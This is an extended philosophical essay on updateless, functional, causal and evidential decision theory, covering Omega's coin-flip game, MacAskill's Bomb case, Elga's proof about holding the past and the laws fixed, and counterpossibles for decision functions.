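Defenders of paying sometimes offer a symmetrical version. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. Either way, people who pay end up $9,900 better off and people who refuse get nothing. That is a good argument for paying in the symmetrical game, but an evidential decision theorist who updates can pay there too, because her paying on heads is strong evidence that she would have paid on tails. The symmetrical game gives her no reason to pay in Nesov's game, where she already knows that no reward is coming.

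A reader of Nesov's post raised a different difficulty by inventing No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose you think beforehand that you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is then worth $4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000p, so you should choose to pay only if p is below about 33%. Other readers answered that once Omega is standing in front of you, No-mega hardly matters. An updateless agent can't reason quite like that, since she isn't supposed to revise her probabilities when Omega appears. She has to argue instead that Omega was much more likely than No-mega from the start. How good her policy is therefore depends on her prior, and the theory doesn't specify which prior she should have.

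In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe a card game with the same structure as Nesov's problem but no magical predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who understands how Alice thinks, then states his probability that the card is high. Alice loses the square of that probability in dollars, so she loses nothing if he is sure the card is low, 25 cents if he thinks high and low are equally likely, and $1 if he is sure it is high.

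Alice draws a low card. If she shows it she loses nothing, and if she hides it she loses 25 cents. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will know that any card she hides is high, and the policy will cost her an average of 50 cents a game. Hiding every card costs 25 cents. Alice with a low card is like the person Omega asks for $100, because both must give up money for the sake of a situation they know they aren't in. A player who expects more rounds has an ordinary causal reason to hide a low card, but only an updateless player hides it when the game will never be repeated.

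Demski and Garrabrant call the theory elegant but add that it makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. No human can do that, and Nesov's player had never imagined the game he faced. For him, "the policy that looked best beforehand" can only mean the policy that would have looked best if he had thought about the game in advance.

### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case he calls Bomb. You face two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago predicted your choice by running a simulation of you. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted that you would take Right, and otherwise left it empty. She errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. In a note, she explains that she predicted Right and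 therefore put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, with a happy life ahead of you, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

Causal and evidential decision theory recommend paying the $100. Functional decision theory recommends taking Left, because if your decision function returned "Left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it, the box would be empty, and you would save $100. MacAskill thinks this breaks a rule any theory of choice should respect, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: when you know exactly what each option will bring, you should take the one that brings the most.

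How bad would burning have to be before Left stopped being the best policy? Call its cost in dollars L. People who would take Left even on seeing a bomb find one only when the predictor errs, so they expect to lose L × 10⁻²⁴. People who would take Right on seeing a bomb nearly always find one, and expect to lose almost exactly $100. The two are equal when

L = 100 × 10²⁴ = 10²⁶

That is a hundred trillion trillion dollars, or roughly what the world economy at its present size would produce in a trillion years. Left is the better policy as long as burning to death is less bad for you than losing that much. Few people can object that no saving could justify the risk, because most would drive a mile to save $100. Driving a mile carries a chance of death of very roughly one in a hundred million, which is about ten thousand trillion times the risk from the policy of taking Left.

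The case for Left depends on the predictor's very low error rate. With the 99% predictor of the earlier problems, Left would stop being the best policy once burning cost more than $9,900, and an updateless agent would take Right. She would also take Right if she had any serious doubt about the story. Suppose she values her life at $10 million. If her prior gives a chance above one in 100,000 that the predictor is a fraud who puts a bomb in Left regardless, the policy of taking Left costs her more than $100 on average. A real person who found such a note should therefore pay, whichever theory she holds. The theories disagree only about someone who was certain of the setup from the start.

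They also disagree only if the simulation saw a bomb. A commenter on MacAskill's essay noticed that he doesn't say whether it did. If the simulated you saw an empty Left box, then what you do when you see a bomb didn't affect the prediction. The best policy in that case is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it isn't, so an updateless agent who sees the bomb takes Right and pays the $100.

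If the simulation did see a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. The same commenter thinks a selfish person should still take Right, since nothing she does matters to her if she is the simulation, and Left kills her if she isn't. Updateless decision theory can't represent her selfish preferences as they stand, because it assigns values to whole histories of the world, and a history doesn't specify which person in it she is.

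### Judging a policy by its unluckiest branch

Demski, answering MacAskill, compares the person who sees the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour and lost. The gambler would be silly to call the bet bad because he now knows the result. Demski argues that you likewise can't fault a policy for the one case in a trillion trillion where it turns out badly. He adds that a decision problem should explain how agents get into it. MacAskill's story does this by stating the error rate, which implies that people disposed to take Left almost never meet a bomb.

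The comparison fits the policy better than the act. A gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, but the person looking at the bomb can still walk away for $100. She is more like a gambler who has lost and finds that he could leave without paying. MacAskill can agree that the bet was excellent and still ask why she should honor it when nobody is left to collect on it.

Schwarz makes the same point with a blackmail case. You can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and you know that nothing similar will happen to you again. Functional decision theory tells you to refuse, because a blackmailer who foresaw your refusal would probably have left you alone. Schwarz replies that you have already been blackmailed, so "not being blackmailed isn't on the table". He calls the theory's advice insane in this case, in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem and in the twin prisoner's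 dilemma. He also admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

That also seems right about Bomb. According to Guaranteed Payoffs, the facts you now know should settle what you do. An updateless theorist denies this whenever somebody has predicted your response to those facts.

### Older versions of the idea

Well before 2009, philosophers were arguing that people should keep to their plans despite later temptation. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* traces the choice of whole policies to David Gauthier, and Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares did not mention him. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier described a "constrained maximiser", who cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when she could gain by cheating them. She benefits from this disposition because others can partly see that she has it. Gauthier held that if it is rational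 to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

By 1994 Gauthier had narrowed the claim: you should carry out a plan only as long as you expect to do better by carrying it out than if you had never adopted it. By this test the hitchhiker should pay, because paying $1,000 still leaves him far better off than if he had never been willing to pay. Someone whose coin has landed tails should not pay, because without the plan she would keep her $100. Someone who sees the bomb should also abandon the plan. Gauthier's later view therefore agrees with Dai about the hitchhiker, who has already benefited from the plan, and with the critics about the other two cases.

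Edward McClennen's resolute chooser, from *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), adopts a plan and then sticks to it because she adopted it, even if she would otherwise prefer something else when the time comes. By this rule, the hitchhiker should keep a resolution he made in the desert, but the rule doesn't apply to Nesov's player, who never made one.

Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory (2010) drops that requirement. Under it, you should do what you would have bound yourself to do at the outset, given the chance and the probabilities you had then. Apart from the choice of counterfactual, it seems to recommend the same choices as Dai's theory, including in Bomb. To handle players who set out to falsify the prediction, Meacham rules out their policies, whereas MacDermott and colleagues reword the predictor's rule.

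### Commitment instead of rational choice

A proposal from July 2026 keeps the updateless advice but agrees with critics that following it can be irrational. Everyone agrees that binding yourself in advance can be beneficial, so the proposal recommends committing now, permanently, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed yourself to. Decision theory would still determine which acts are rational, and a separate "commitment theory" would determine what the general commitment requires. A committed person in Bomb takes Left out of loyalty to her past self, while admitting that the act is irrational.

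MacAskill had similarly suggested using causal decision theory to assess acts and characters separately. Defecting can then be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though it is better to be the kind of person who cooperates.

Both suggestions explain why a causal decision theorist would want to become someone who pays drivers and refuses blackmailers. Neither gives her a causal reason to pay Omega if she first considers the question after the coin has landed, because by then making a commitment or improving her character can't bring her $10,000. The 2026 proposal covers her only if she had already made the general commitment and Omega's prediction took it into account. Its author replies that hardly anyone has been modelled closely enough before making the commitment for this limitation to matter. That may be true of people, but it is less obviously true of Nesov's player, whom Omega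 could predict all along.

It is also unclear why the committed person should follow through. If she cares more about loyalty to her past self than about her life, causal decision theory already recommends Left, so she needs no second theory. If she doesn't, the proposal describes what she will do without giving her a reason to do it. She also still needs a prior and a way of supposing that she had committed to something else in order to judge what would have been good to commit to. The proposal's author doubts that it can avoid such questions in the end.

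### Predictors as players in a game

Another argument from July 2026, which accompanies a pragmatic version of functional decision theory, starts from a distinction between two kinds of predictor. A straight predictor, like the one in the original Newcomb problem, foresees what you will actually do and changes nothing you can see before you do it. A counterfactual predictor, like the driver, Omega or the predictor with the transparent boxes, works out what you would do in a situation that may never arise.

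In Bomb, a straight predictor couldn't leave a reliable note, because you would read it before choosing and what it should say depends on your choice. To leave one, a predictor has to work out what you would do if you found a note and a bomb. The argument is that a predictor who does this is in effect another player responding to your strategy, which makes the problem a game.

Bomb then resembles extortion by ransomware. A criminal can lock a company's files and demand $100 to release them. An attack leaves him worse off if the company refuses, so he attacks only companies he expects to pay. A company known never to pay is almost never attacked. Once in a trillion trillion times, the criminal misjudges such a company, and it loses its files by refusing. Nobody would call its policy foolish for this, since players often accept a loss in one branch of a game to gain in the others.

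The comparison makes taking Left less bizarre by adding a motive. The criminal avoids companies that refuse because refusal costs him money, whereas MacAskill's predictor is dead and has no motive. The company's refusal also looks sensible partly because we imagine other criminals watching, but the person with the bomb has no reputation to protect.

Game theorists have their own version of the dispute, about whether to carry out a threat or promise when doing so no longer benefits you. Their standard test, subgame perfection, requires a strategy to be the best one from every point the game could reach, however unlikely. By that test, the company should pay once its files are locked, and you should take Right. Demski describes updateless decision theory as what you get in single-player games when you drop that requirement.

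## Can an agent hold both the past and the laws of nature fixed?

In a deterministic world, a causal decision theorist can't hold both the past and the laws of nature fixed when considering what would happen if an agent chose otherwise. She would like to, because both seem to be beyond the agent's influence. But if the agent in fact leaves her hand down, there is no possible world with the same past and laws in which she raises it.

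Any account of what would have happened if she had raised it must therefore give something up. Gallow (2021), in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, presents the problem as a conflict between four claims that all look true:

1. If she had chosen differently, nothing would have broken the laws (there would have been no "miracle").
2. If she had chosen differently, the universe would have had the same initial conditions.
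3. If she had chosen differently, at least one thing that is actually true would have been false.
4. If two things would have been so, then anything that necessarily follows from them together would have been so too.

Given determinism, every truth follows from the initial conditions and the absence of miracles. The first, second and fourth claims therefore imply that every truth would still have been true if she had chosen differently, which contradicts the third. Using counterfactuals in decision theory requires the third claim, because without it every option would have the same value. Lewis gives up the first claim by allowing a small breach of the laws, while Cian Dorr gives up the second.

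Both accounts leave the prediction unchanged, so it hardly matters which is right in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Arif Ahmed showed that it matters a great deal when the agent is betting on the past or the laws of nature.

### Two bets that go wrong

McNamara gives the simplest bet of this kind in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*. You win $1 if the past and the laws determine that you accept the bet, and lose $1 if they don't. You are certain of determinism. If you accept, then the past and the laws determined that you would, so you are certain to win $1.

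A causal decision theorist can still end up declining the bet. Suppose the bet concerns the actual past and laws, and she holds both fixed. If p is her credence that she will accept, it is also her credence that the past and laws determine her to accept. Accepting is then worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, and declining is worth 0. So if she initially thinks she will probably decline, she should decline.

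Ahmed's cases don't depend on what the agent expects to do. In Betting on the laws, L is a deterministic theory that you are almost certain is true. You can endorse it or deny it, and you win $1 if you are right. Obviously you should endorse it. But suppose we use Lewis's account of counterfactuals, and suppose that you would win by endorsing L. This could be so in two ways:

- You do endorse L, and L is true. In the closest world where you deny it, the past is the same until a small miracle changes what you say. L is therefore false in that world, and your denial is correct. You would have won by denying L too.
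- You deny L, but L is true in the closest world where you endorse it. That world shares our past, and in it L and that past lead to your endorsing L. If L were true in our world, they would have led to the same thing here. They didn't, so L is false and your denial wins.

Denying L would win in every case where endorsing it would. You therefore can't be more confident that endorsing L would win than that denying it would, so causal decision theory permits you to deny L even though you are almost certain it is true. If you give any credence to the possibility that L would be false whatever you did, causal decision theory requires you to deny L.

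Gallow changes the prizes so that the mistake costs more. You are certain that the laws are deterministic and that no miracles happen. One bet pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is. The other pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is. If you take the first bet, you get $10, but on Lewis's account you would have got $11 from the second, because choosing it would have taken a miracle. If you take the second, you get $1, and by the same reasoning you would have got nothing from the first. The second bet looks $1 better either way, so you take it and collect $1 instead of $10.

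In Ahmed's other case, Betting on the Past, you choose between two bets. H is a detailed proposition about the state of the world at some moment long ago. Given L, you will take the first bet if H is true and the second if H is false.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | Win $1 | Lose $10 |
| Second bet | Win $10 | Lose $1 |

The second bet is $9 better in each column, so it dominates the first. But you are almost certain that you will win $1 if you take the first bet and lose $1 if you take the second. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment compares the dominant option in a similar case to betting that you are not taking that very bet.

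These cases only require an agent who is confident of a deterministic theory, such as Newtonian mechanics, whether or not the world is deterministic.

### Elga's proof

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proved that no account of counterfactuals can give a causal decision theorist both of the verdicts she wants, so she cannot solve the problem by replacing Lewis's account.

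The proof uses two problems in which you can raise your hand or leave it down. D is a deterministic theory that you think is more likely true than false. H is the proposition that the world in 1900 was in a state which, together with D, entails that you now raise your hand. In the first problem, you endorse D by raising your hand and deny it by leaving your hand down. You score 1 for being right and 0 for being wrong.

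Elga calls the second problem Newcomb on the past. You get a large prize M if H is true, and a small prize T for leaving your hand down. If M is $1,000,000 and T is $1,000, these are the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, where H being true corresponds to the box being full and raising your hand corresponds to taking one box. You can't influence what happened in 1900, so the dominance argument favors leaving your hand down.

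The letters a to f stand for the probabilities you get from a supposition function, such as conditioning or imaging:

| | H and D | H without D | D without H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing your hand is up | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing your hand is down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros mark impossible combinations. If D is true, your hand goes up when H is true and stays down when H is false.

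In the first problem, the expected score for raising your hand is the probability that D is true, which is a. The expected score for leaving it down is the probability that D is false, which is d + f. To get the verdict that you should endorse D, we need

a > d + f

In the second problem, raising your hand is worth M(a + b) and leaving it down is worth Md + T. To get the causal verdict, we need M(a + b) < Md + T, or a + b − d < T/M. The dominance argument doesn't depend on the size of the prizes, so this must hold however small T is compared with M. That requires

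a + b ≤ d

So a is at most d − b but more than d + f. Therefore d + f < d − b, which means b + f < 0. Probabilities can't be negative, so no supposition function gives both verdicts.

Elga also proves that you can't hold both H and D fixed. If you did, each would keep its probability whichever act you supposed. For D, this means that a and e both equal your credence in D. For H, it means that d equals a + b. The second row must add up to 1, so (a + b) + a + f = 1, and a can't be more than one half. This contradicts the assumption that you think D is more likely to be true than false.

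The proof covers every theory that values acts using a single supposition function. These include Gibbard and Harper's theory, evidential decision theory, and Lewis's theory if his dependency hypotheses yield the same function in both problems. Defenders of evidential decision theory escape the contradiction by raising their hands in Newcomb on the past. The proof doesn't show that two-boxing is wrong in the ordinary Newcomb's Problem.

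Some philosophers would reject the first verdict. Adam Bales has expressed sympathy for the idea that, if laws are only summaries of what happens, our choices in a deterministic world do influence them. Others would do without supposition functions. Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory gives both verdicts without them, though it faces a proposed counterexample. But most replies start from the counterfactuals.

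### Letting the past vary

Dorr thinks that if you had chosen differently, the laws would have held without exception and the past would have been slightly different all the way back. One of his arguments, which McNamara repeats, concerns Frank, a philosopher who has spent his career defending a true deterministic law. Lewis's account has the absurd-sounding consequence that if somebody had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have been false and Frank would have devoted his career to a mistake.

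The differences in the past that Dorr accepts are microscopic. They don't change visible history, including what a predictor wrote down yesterday, so a causal decision theorist who adopts his account still takes both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's Problem. She also endorses the laws she believes in and takes the first bet in Betting on the past.

The same problem arises when the bet is about the microscopic past. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) imagine a scientist who is convinced of determinism and almost certain that the universe was once in a particular exact state. She must endorse or deny, in the conclusion of a paper, that the universe was in that state. On Dorr's account, the past would have been different if she had written the opposite, so the argument that permitted her to deny L also permits her to deny a fact about the past.

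Dorr's defence is that people spend their lives trying to discover the laws, while hardly anyone cares how the atoms were arranged at some past moment. He also suggests that we shouldn't trust our judgements about agents in such strange situations. Williamson and Sandgren answer that Newcomb's problem is strange too, and that a good theory of English conditionals is little help to someone who loses money by betting against her own beliefs. They seem right. Dorr may well have described how people talk about what would have happened, but a decision theorist also needs counterfactuals that a person can safely bet on.

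### Refusing to combine the past and the laws

Gallow keeps the first three claims and gives up the fourth. On his view, a counterfactual about what your choice would cause is true if a correct causal model supports it. The model contains variables, such as which bet you take and whether there is a miracle, and equations for how some variables influence others. To suppose that you take the other bet, you change the variable for your bet and hold fixed everything it doesn't influence. Your choice doesn't influence whether there is a miracle, so there would still have been no miracle, and you should take the bet that pays $10. For a bet on the initial conditions, a second model that includes a variable for them gives the sensible answer.

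But no correct model contains your choice, the miracle and the initial conditions together, because a model's variables must be able to take any combination of values, and these three can't. So although the laws would have held, and the initial conditions would have been the same, it doesn't follow that the laws would have held with the same initial conditions. Gallow avoids Elga's contradiction because the counterfactuals no longer fit into one probability function.

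Schwarz lists eleven doubts about this in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. One concerns the claim that your choice doesn't influence whether a miracle occurs. On Lewis's account, a miracle would have occurred if you had chosen differently, which looks like influence. Gallow replies that we must also consider worlds where you make your actual choice in a slightly different way, and some of those contain miracles too, so your choice doesn't determine whether a miracle occurs. Schwarz objects that these worlds shouldn't count, because no other world is as similar to ours as ours is to itself.

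Bets that combine the past and the laws raise another doubt. Suppose a deal pays $2 if there are no miracles and the initial conditions are as you believe, $1 if only one of these is so, and nothing if neither is. This deal is the sum of two $1 bets that Gallow thinks you should value. But he has no model for the combined deal, so he can't say what you should do.

He answered Schwarz with the example of a coin that you must flip in order to bet. It can be reasonable to pay 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the coin doesn't land heads, and to do the same for tails, but it would be foolish to pay for a bet that it lands neither way. So it can be reasonable to bet on each of two claims but not on both being true. But Schwarz's deal adds up the prizes, and if you do that with the two coin bets, you pay $1 and always get $1 back.

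Gallow leaves cases that combine the past and the laws unresolved, because he finds it unclear which choice is rational in them. That is plausible for some elaborate bets, but harder to accept for McNamara's $1 bet, which also combines the two and has an obvious answer.

### Impossible worlds and the word "actual"

Williamson and Sandgren offer two other ways to keep the laws fixed. The first, which builds on work by Daniel Nolan, allows the closest world to be an impossible one. If L and the past lead to your endorsing L, the closest world where you deny L still has the same past and still obeys L. Apart from the impossibility needed for you to deny L, that world should be as much like a possible world as it can be. Otherwise, every counterfactual would be trivially true. In such a world you deny a true theory and lose. The zeros in Elga's table are no longer required, because the combinations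 they rule out are now among the worlds considered.

The second way needs only possible worlds, but it reinterprets the bet as a bet about the actual world. When scientists argue about L, they want to know whether it holds in the actual world. Suppose it does, and you endorse it. In the closest world where you deny L, a miracle occurs and L fails. But because L is true in the actual world, you would have lost the bet by denying it.

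This solution has a technical drawback. Whether L holds in one particular world doesn't vary from world to world, so on many standard accounts of probability you would have to be certain either that it does or that it doesn't. An opponent can also insist that the bet is about whichever world your choice would lead to. Williamson and Sandgren reply that such a bet isn't a coherent decision, because how your prize depends on your choice would itself depend on your choice.

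Both repairs solve the problem about the laws but make the other one worse, as Williamson and Sandgren admit. Once it makes sense to ask what would happen if you did something that the past and the laws rule out, dominance favours the wrong option in Betting on the past. The second repair also allows a bet that costs you $10 if you actually take it and pays $100 if you actually don't. Declining leaves you even and nobody can win the bet, yet you should take it by the causal calculation unless you are more than about 91% sure that you will.

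They therefore add a rule from an earlier paper, Sandgren and Williamson (2020), *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*: before working out what an act is worth, cross out any outcome that you know would break the laws. Simone, for example, is 99% sure of a proposition about the past. If she bets on it, she gets a $10,000 car if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. She also knows that if it is true, the laws determine that she won't bet. The ordinary causal calculation values betting at

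0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = 9,899.90

but the car belongs to an outcome that she knows can't happen lawfully. With that outcome crossed out, betting is worth −$10 and she should decline.

Sandgren and Williamson call the result Selective Causal Decision Theory. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the player crosses out no outcomes, since she can take both boxes and find the million without breaking any law, however unlikely that is. But it is unclear how sure she must be before she crosses an outcome out. If she must be certain, a drop in her confidence from 100% to 99.99% can reverse the theory's advice. If a lower threshold is enough, someone must specify and justify it. Sandgren and Williamson leave the question open.

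### Switching between theories

Kment thinks you should evaluate an act using evidential decision theory on the assumption that facts beyond your influence determine your choice, and using causal decision theory on the assumption that they don't. The act's value is the average of the two results, weighted by how likely you think each assumption is. In Betting on the past, you are certain, or nearly so, that such facts determine your choice. The evidential result therefore gets all or nearly all the weight, and you take the sensible bet.

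This changes the ordinary Newcomb problem too. A player who is certain of determinism will one-box. Suppose the other players weight the evidential result simply by their credence w that something beyond their influence determines their choice. Against a 99% predictor, the evidential calculation favours one-boxing by $979,000 and the causal calculation favours two-boxing by $1,000. One-boxing is better overall if

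979,000w > 1,000(1 − w)

which is true whenever w is above about 0.1%. Few people can be so sure that determinism is false. Kment accepts that his view sometimes disagrees with orthodox causal decision theory about Newcomb cases, and he rejects the general dominance principle behind two-boxing. But on this way of setting the weights, almost every causal decision theorist should become a one-boxer.

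McNamara wants to keep two-boxing and argues that what we hold fixed varies with context. Depending on the conversation, it can sound right to say that if Caesar had fought in Korea, he would have used nuclear weapons, or that he would have used catapults. On this view, when you make a decision, you should hold fixed the answer to whatever question the problem raises, provided that you can't influence the answer and every possible answer leaves all your options open. When you bet on the laws, the question is whether L is true, so you hold that fixed and endorse L. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money is in the opaque box, so you hold that fixed and take both boxes.

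Betting on the past raises two questions. One is whether H is true, and holding the answer fixed favours the second bet. The other is whether L is true, L is false and H is true, or both are false. The answer to this question also determines the prizes, because if L is true you will win $1 with the first bet and lose $1 with the second. Holding this answer fixed favours the first bet. You can't hold both answers fixed, since some combinations of answers would leave you with only one option, so McNamara holds neither fixed. In his theory, your credence in each counterfactual then equals the corresponding conditional probability. The first bet is therefore worth about $1 and the second about −$1, as in evidential decision theory.

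A one-boxer will ask why Newcomb's problem doesn't also raise the question of whether the predictor is right. McNamara answers that the player can influence this, because the prediction has already been made and she can make it wrong by what she does now. That is a good answer for the ordinary problem. But Elga worried that, on this approach, it would be hard to say in general how the right supposition depends on the decision, and the rule about questions still leaves room to argue over which questions a problem raises.

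### Rejecting the setup

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco points out that Elga's proof uses the same credences in both problems. But the prizes differ, and a causal decision theorist's credences can depend on the prizes. In the Damascus case, the man's view of where Death will be changes as he notices which way he is leaning. Similarly, an agent who sees the prizes in Newcomb on the past may become surer that she will leave her hand down, and therefore surer that H is false. In Betting on the laws, she may become surer that she will raise it. The letters a to f can then stand for different numbers in the two problems, so the two inequalities no longer conflict.

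This is a fair answer to the proof as Elga states it, but it doesn't help anyone who uses Lewis's account of counterfactuals. On that account, denying L is at least as good as endorsing it, whatever her credences are. She would still need a kind of supposition that gives the right answer in each problem separately.

James Joyce rejects the cases themselves. If the states in a decision table specify enough of the past and the laws to entail what Alice does, then she could not have done otherwise in any of them, and so could not have done better. Joyce thinks an agent who reasons with such a table is only finding out what she will do. Betting on the past is therefore not a genuine Newcomb decision, and the dominance argument doesn't apply to it. Joyce can still say that Alice makes real decisions in a deterministic world, because she can use states such as "rain" and "no rain" when deciding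 whether to take an umbrella.

Sandgren and Williamson find it odd that Alice should lose her choice just because she cares about a proposition that determines it. They also describe a problem with three acts and three possible states, where each state rules out a different act. The first act pays $100 in the state that rules it out and nothing in the others. The second and third each pay $10 in the two states that allow them. Every state leaves Alice a choice between two acts, so she does have a decision to make, and she obviously shouldn't choose the first act. To explain why, Joyce would need a way to ignore the $100.

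### What follows for one-boxers and two-boxers

The proposals differ most over Newcomb on the past:

| | Betting on the laws | Newcomb on the past | Ordinary Newcomb problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential decision theory | Endorse | Hand up | One box |
| Causal theory with Lewis's miracles | May deny | Hand down | Two boxes |
| Causal theory with Dorr's counterfactuals | Endorse | Hand up | Two boxes |
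| Gallow | Endorse | Hand down | Two boxes |
| Impossible worlds alone | Endorse | Hand down | Two boxes |
| Impossible worlds with the selective rule | Endorse | Hand up | Two boxes |
| Kment | Endorse, in some versions | Hand up | Depends on beliefs about determinism |
| McNamara | Endorse | Hand up | Two boxes |

A two-boxer can still favor taking both boxes in the ordinary problem, but she can no longer defend that choice just by saying that she can't influence the past. If she leaves her hand down in Newcomb on the past, the same reasoning says she should take the second bet in Betting on the past, which she is almost certain to lose. If she raises her hand, she has to explain why she should treat a state of the world in 1900 differently from a prediction made yesterday.

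The natural explanation is that a predictor, unlike the laws, can be wrong. Suppose, then, that the agent is certain the predictor measured the exact state of the world and calculated her choice from the true laws without error. Taking both boxes and finding the million would then break the laws, just as leaving her hand down would if H and D were both true. Dorr's counterfactuals, the selective rule and McNamara's questions all seem to favor taking one box against this predictor. A causal decision theorist who accepts any of them would take both boxes only when she thinks the predictor could be wrong.

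Evidential decision theory gives sensible answers to all of these bets without modification, which counts in its favour. But this does little to support one-boxing against a fallible predictor. In the deterministic cases, the agent believes the tempting outcome is impossible, whereas taking both boxes and finding the million in the ordinary problem is only unlikely, and two-boxers have always said that its probability shouldn't matter.

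Functional decision theorists can try to hold both the past and the laws fixed. Whether a given state of the world in 1900 leads to a raised hand depends partly on what the agent's decision procedure returns when someone eventually runs it. The agent can therefore suppose that her procedure returns something else, so that the same state leads to a different action under the same laws. Whether H stays true then depends on whether we define H by listing the states or by saying where they lead. This approach leaves the past and the laws unchanged, but the agent has to suppose that a computation has a result it could not have.

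## What would follow if a decision procedure gave an output it does not give?

A decision function's output is mathematically fixed, so an agent using functional decision theory has to suppose something impossible whenever she considers an option she goes on to reject. Philosophers call a counterfactual with a logically or mathematically impossible "if" clause a counterpossible, and writers on functional decision theory often call it a "logical counterfactual". For example, "if my decision function returned 'two boxes', the opaque box would be empty" is a counterpossible when the function in fact returns "one box".

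Yudkowsky and Soares say the "main drawback" of their theory compared with causal decision theory is the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles. The usual accounts of counterfactuals don't help, because they rely on the closest possible world where the "if" clause holds, and no such world exists here. Lewis counted all counterpossibles as true, so on his view, if the function returned "two boxes", the opaque box would be both full and empty.

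Schwarz gets a similar result from the way mathematicians talk. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. Since everything follows from a contradiction, the same standard implies that if functional decision theory recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical", because people already manage this kind of reasoning. Mathematicians can work out what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. A functional agent also needs to evaluate only a narrow range of counterpossibles, those about how particular predictors would respond to a different output.

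The comparison with mathematicians is less useful than it seems. A mathematician who asks what follows if a conjecture is false wants to know what to believe if she learns that it is false. An undecided agent can reason the same way about her own output, but then she is using it as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares want her to ignore some of what that evidence suggests, such as whether she has a lesion.

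They also considered letting the agent ask what would happen if she used a different decision function, which is at least possible. They rejected this because the predictor has modelled the function she really uses. To keep the prediction in line with her choice, she would have to suppose that the model also behaves like the new function, and they thought this reintroduced the impossibility.

### Two meanings of "my algorithm"

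Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024) defends a similar way of avoiding the impossibility. "If the mayor had been a woman" can be about the man who is now mayor, or it can mean that the town had elected somebody else. "If my algorithm had returned 'two boxes'" is ambiguous in the same way. It can be about the particular function I run, whose output could not have been different (the *de re* reading), or about whatever function I run, which might have been a different one (the *de dicto* reading).

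Only the *de re* reading produces a counterpossible. Kocurek, himself a causal decision theorist, thinks the *de dicto* reading still yields the advice functional decision theorists want, which is to take one box, to smoke in the lesion case, and to stay in Damascus if the journey to Aleppo is unpleasant. Schwarz had earlier asked why an agent shouldn't simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a given option.

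The readings coincide under an assumption that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. Let δ be the function you actually run. The assumption is that you would remain certain that you run δ in both of these cases:

- You suppose that whatever function you run returns "two boxes".
- You suppose that δ returns "two boxes".

Given some modest further assumptions about supposition, both readings then assign the same value to every option.

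People rarely satisfy this assumption, because they don't know which function describes their decision-making. Someone who supposes that her deliberation ends in two-boxing will naturally conclude that she reasons differently from how she thought. Kocurek allows for exceptions, such as a person who has learned her algorithm from years of therapy or brain scans, or a theorist who is certain she would follow her favourite theory whatever it recommended. The assumption may suit programs that can read their own source code, which functional decision theorists had in mind when they developed their theory.

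But knowing your algorithm isn't enough to satisfy the assumption. A program that knows its source code could still suppose that its code had been different, just as you can know which bus you are on and suppose that you had caught another. Kocurek notes that Counterfactual Robustness also conflicts with Daniel Nolan's principle that any possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. By that principle, a program that supposes a different output should consider a possible world where it runs other code.

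The *de dicto* reading works much like setting the agent's policy in MacDermott and colleagues' graphs. It favours taking one box only if you suppose that you already ran the other function when the predictor studied you. She would then have modelled that function, which answers Yudkowsky and Soares's objection without supposing anything mathematically impossible. But this reading doesn't help with two agents who came to reason alike independently. If you had run a different function, there is no reason to think that an alien who happens to share your present one would have run a different one too.

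### Probabilities for impossible suppositions

An agent who keeps the *de re* reading needs probabilities for what would happen if δ returned something else. Schwarz doubts that the agent can have them. When she supposes that δ returns "two boxes", she presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, since otherwise she couldn't calculate anything. But some of those axioms entail that δ returns "one box", and the laws of probability require anyone who is certain of some axioms to be certain of whatever they entail. Her probabilities therefore seem to break those laws.

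Kocurek discusses a simpler version, in which an agent supposes an outright contradiction, A and not-A. If the contradiction has a probability of 1, then A and not-A each have a probability of 1, but the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1.

His answer is that "not" has two meanings here. A theorist who states the laws of probability uses it in the classical way, so that "not-A" is true exactly where A isn't. The agent may use it differently. An intuitionist logician, for example, doesn't accept that every statement is either true or false. Write −A for the theorist's negation and ¬A for the agent's. Under the impossible supposition, the agent's probabilities can then be

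P(A and ¬A) = 1

P(A and −A) = 0

and no law is broken, because the laws apply only to the theorist's negation.

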